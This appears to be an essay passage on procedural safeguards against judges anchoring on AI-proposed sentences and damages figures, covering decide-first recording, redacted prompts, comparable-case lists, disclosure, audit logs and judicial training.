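UNESCO launched non-binding guidelines on AI in courts in December 2025. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* describes human oversight and auditability as central to their 15 principles, and CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* presents the guidelines as practical help for courts and judges. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe on generative AI in courts also stress human oversight, transparency and the ability to trace how AI contributed to a decision. A court could follow principles like these and still show a judge a suggested figure in almost any way, so protection against anchoring depends on specific procedures.

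### Recording the judge's own figure first

Judge Bennett's proposal for the US sentencing guidelines would also work for software. The judge would read the file and enter a sentence, with a line or two of reasons, before the software shows its figure. The judge should enter a single number, because a range as wide as "12 to 60 months" commits the judge to very little.

Neither the English guidance nor Article 14 requires this order, but the AI Act may indirectly encourage it. In the Commission's draft examples, a tool that checks a judge's finished draft for missed factual questions can fall outside the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't suggest the answers. Suppliers could avoid a lot of paperwork by building tools that do only this. Article 6 of the Act also exempts some software that detects deviations from earlier decisions. If deviation alerts qualified for this exemption, the judge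 would decide first but then come under pressure to conform to those decisions.

The decide-first experiments only partly support having judges choose a figure before they see the AI's, because people lost much of their advantage once they saw the AI's wrong assessment. The software might protect judges better if it kept their figure on the screen instead of asking them to approve the AI's.

A busy judge can also treat the first figure as a formality, typing in the prosecutor's demand or the middle of the guideline range and starting to think only after opening the model's answer. A court could look for this in its records, for example by checking how often a judge's first figure equals the demand or was entered within seconds of opening the file.

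It is less clear whether the parties should see the figure a judge writes down before seeing the software's proposal. If a judge wrote 24 months and then imposed 36 after seeing the proposal, the defendant would have unusually good evidence that the software had lengthened the sentence. But judges who expect the defence to read their first figures will be tempted to write vague or high ones. If the court keeps the figures confidential, judges will record them more honestly, but the figures will be less useful to defendants. As a compromise, the court could give the figures to researchers, who would publish only averages.

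Writing down their own figure first can protect judges from anchoring on a demand only if they do it before they learn of the demand. They can do this in a German criminal trial, where the lawyers propose sentences in their closing speeches, after the evidence. But a judge who picks a number before hearing the lawyers may seem to have prejudged the case. The judge may also adjust that number too little afterwards, like the students who extrapolated from the first steps of a multiplication. In a civil case, the claim is often in the first document the judge reads, so the judge's own figure can then protect only against anchoring on the model's figure.

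### Blind prompts

Kapetanovic and colleagues advise leaving irrelevant scores out of prompts. This advice could extend to the parties' demands, since a model can't anchor on a number it isn't given. English judges have already piloted AI for redacting documents, so using it to remove demands is feasible.

In chambers, a clerk or a separate program would remove the parties' figures from a copy of the file, and the judge's software would use only that copy to propose a sum or look for comparable cases. The summary for the judge would still have to include the demands, since the judge must respond to them.

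Removing every trace of the demand is difficult. A defence brief may call the claim "ten times the usual award", or the file may show that the case is in a court that hears only large claims. The English judiciary also warns about "white text", which a computer can read but a person can't see. A party could use it to hide a figure that a clerk wouldn't know to delete. The model might also find the demand if it can search the court's database.

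Many legal systems don't let a court award more than the plaintiff asked for, so a model that hasn't seen the claim could propose an unlawful sum. The court can solve this by applying the limit afterwards. But the model also misses what an honest claim reveals about the injury, which is harder to replace.

Running the model with and without the plaintiff's claim would show how much the claim affects its answer in a particular case. Suppose a plaintiff claims $2 million, and the model's median answer is $500,000 without the claim and $800,000 with it. The claim has moved the median 20% of the way from $500,000 to $2 million. If the judge sees both medians, the higher one becomes another anchor, so the software should show only the median without the claim and log the other.

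### Ranges and comparable cases

Software could supply information on similar awards, which Bystranowski and colleagues recommend and which made mock jurors' awards less variable. The Sedona Conference, a US legal research organisation, published guidelines in 2025 that allow judges to use AI to summarise briefs and to do research, if the research tool was trained on a comprehensive set of reputable legal sources (Texas Bar Practice, *Potential Judicial Uses for AI or Generative AI*, 2025).

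Instead of a single figure, the software could show the judge every award that met certain criteria, such as the type of injury and the plaintiff's age, with the number of cases found. The court should fix the criteria before anyone enters the claim. Otherwise the claim can choose the cases. For example, suppose nine past awards fit the injury:

| Cases shown to the judge | Awards | Median |
|---|---|---|
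| All nine | $100,000, $150,000, $200,000, $250,000, $300,000, $400,000, $500,000, $800,000, $1.5 million | $300,000 |
| The three closest to a claim of $1.2 million | $500,000, $800,000, $1.5 million | $800,000 |

A language model given "serious injury, $1.2 million claimed" could easily produce the second list by accident, because it may search for cases that resemble both the injury and the amount.

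A range can anchor too. A judge who would have given 18 months and sees a range of 24 to 48 may move up to 24 and still feel lenient, and a judge with no firm view may choose the middle. Lin and Li's results on drunk driving suggest that an exact recommendation and a range influence judges differently, but they don't show that a range has no influence. The Canadian judges who awarded more after a reminder of the damages cap suggest that even a number far above the right award can raise what a judge awards.

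Using comparable cases also carries forward the effect of the demands made in them. A court can reduce this effect by including some cases where nobody named a figure, but it may not find many.

### Reasons for following as well as for departing

Some Chinese courts make judges justify a ruling that deviates from earlier ones, and US federal judges must explain a sentence outside the guideline range. A similar duty for an AI's figure would make disagreeing more work than agreeing, though it seems reasonable to ask for reasons only when a judge disagrees with a standard, since agreement needs less explanation. A judge who thinks 32 months is right and sees an AI figure of 36 may decide that the four-month difference doesn't justify writing another page of reasons or talking to a superior. The defendant then serves four extra months, and anyone reading the record would think the judge agreed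 with the AI.

*Loomis* suggests a better rule. It requires Wisconsin judges to explain the factors that independently support a sentence, even when the sentence is consistent with the risk score. Under a similar rule for language models, a judge who adopted a model's suggestion of 36 months would have to explain why the facts justified that sentence, without citing the model. A court could also let judges depart from the model's suggestion without giving reasons. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is closer to this idea, since it calls for people to be able to disregard or override a system's output in any situation.

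There is little evidence that having judges write reasons reduces anchoring in court. Written reasons can expose a factual error, but a judge can sincerely justify a number that an anchor influenced. The facts that justify 36 months will usually justify 32 as well, so an appeal court can't tell from the reasons whether an anchor changed the sentence.

Language models also make reasons easy to produce. A judge can ask the model that proposed 36 months to explain why that figure is right and receive three good paragraphs in a few seconds. The duty to give reasons would then lose much of its value, because it would no longer slow the judge down. A rule on reasons would need to stop judges from using the same software to write them, at least for the paragraph on the figure itself, and a court may find that hard to enforce.

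### Disclosure and access for both parties

Judges who consult AI risk relying on information that the parties have had no chance to rebut, according to the Sedona guidelines, *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025). This is a particular concern when the AI proposes a figure, because a defence lawyer can't challenge a number they don't know exists.

Rules on disclosing AI use differ widely between jurisdictions. In England and Wales, judges generally need not describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, which seems to include questions put to a chatbot. Canada's Federal Court has required the parties to declare AI-generated content since May 2024, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission. In Brazil, a judge who drafts with generative AI may choose whether to mention this in the ruling, but the court's system must record the use automatically. Once the high-risk rules apply in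 the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act will entitle people affected by certain decisions to an explanation of the AI system's role.

Proper disclosure would require the court, before it decides, to send both sides the proposed figure, the prompt, the comparable cases and the product's name and version, and to give them time to respond. Both sides should also be able to run the system, which defence lawyers in Shanghai cannot do.

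Disclosure lets the parties correct factual errors, but it could either weaken or strengthen anchoring. Defence lawyers might request sentences closer to a court's official prediction of 36 months, as they moved towards the prosecutor's demand in the German experiments, and the prediction would then influence the judge again through the defence's request. The parties might also cite the prediction in settlement talks and plea bargains, where no judge would check it.

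If the parties can use the court's system, one with enough money could also manipulate the result by submitting a thousand versions of its argument and filing the one that produced the most favorable figure. The court could limit the number of runs, or let the parties use the system only after they have filed their arguments.

Loomis never saw the secret COMPAS formula, and the court thought it was enough that he could check the answers and public records that went into his score. Disclosing a language model's formula would not help much, because a lawyer could not tell from billions of numerical settings why the model answered 36. The results of a paired-prompt audit would be more useful.

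### Logs and regular audits

Brazil provides for automatic records, the Council of Europe's draft guidelines include traceability, and UNESCO's include auditability. All three support keeping a log. Laux and Ruschemeier mention that recorded decisions can reveal bias that no single decision could show. The Wisconsin court warned that tools need monitoring and updating after a court adopts them.

Under the AI Act, organisations that use a high-risk system must keep its automatic records for at least six months, but many appeals take longer. These records could include the figure the software proposed and when it did so, but not the figure the judge had in mind beforehand. A court would have to record the judge's first figure itself.

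Even with a complete log, it is hard to tell whether the software affects an individual judge's sentences. Suppose sentences for one type of crime have a standard deviation of ten months and the software lengthens them by two months. To have an 80% chance of detecting that shift at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 390 sentences with the software and 390 without. Few judges pass that many sentences for the same crime in a year. Courts would have to pool judges' records, or study cases where a typing error or software update changed the software's proposal but not the case itself.

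Auditing the model takes far less time. In England and Wales, a steering group under the lead judge for AI will assess legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before a new product or use goes ahead. It could also require a test of how far the product follows a demand. Without a limit set in advance, though, an audit may change nothing, because a court that has already paid for a product and finds an anchoring index of 0.3 will be tempted to accept it.

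### Training

Almost all bodies that have issued guidance recommend training, which is the cheapest safeguard. England's Judicial College offers sessions and recorded material on AI. Courts have so far had good reason to concentrate on invented citations and confidentiality, but learning to check citations does not teach a judge about anchoring.

The evidence that training would help is mixed, since debiasing reduced anchoring in the large preregistered experiment but did not remove it. Bennett also worries about the bias blind spot, the tendency to notice bias in others but not in oneself. Because of it, judges who attend a lecture on anchoring may think mainly of how it affects their colleagues.

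An exercise might convince judges that anchoring affects them better than a lecture would. Forty judges could read the same burglary file, with a demand of 12 months in half the copies and 36 in the others, and write down a sentence. If the anchoring index is 0.375 and the judges' sentences have a standard deviation of ten months, the two averages should differ by about nine months, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. Showing the judges both averages would let them see an effect that none of them could detect in their own answer.

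Laux and Ruschemeier discuss measures that US courts have considered against racial and gender bias, such as reminders built into the software, a slower pace and simpler tasks. A slower pace may be the most useful, since mental load strengthens anchoring and a busy judge can soon forget a lecture on bias. It also conflicts most with the reason many courts buy AI, which is to decide more cases with the same number of judges.

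Laux and Ruschemeier warn that people who learn about automation bias may start to discount sound output. Suppose a prosecutor's demand of 48 months has raised a judge's intended sentence from 24 months to 31, and a model that has not seen the demand suggests 24. A judge trained only in the dangers of software may dismiss the model's figure and impose 31 months.
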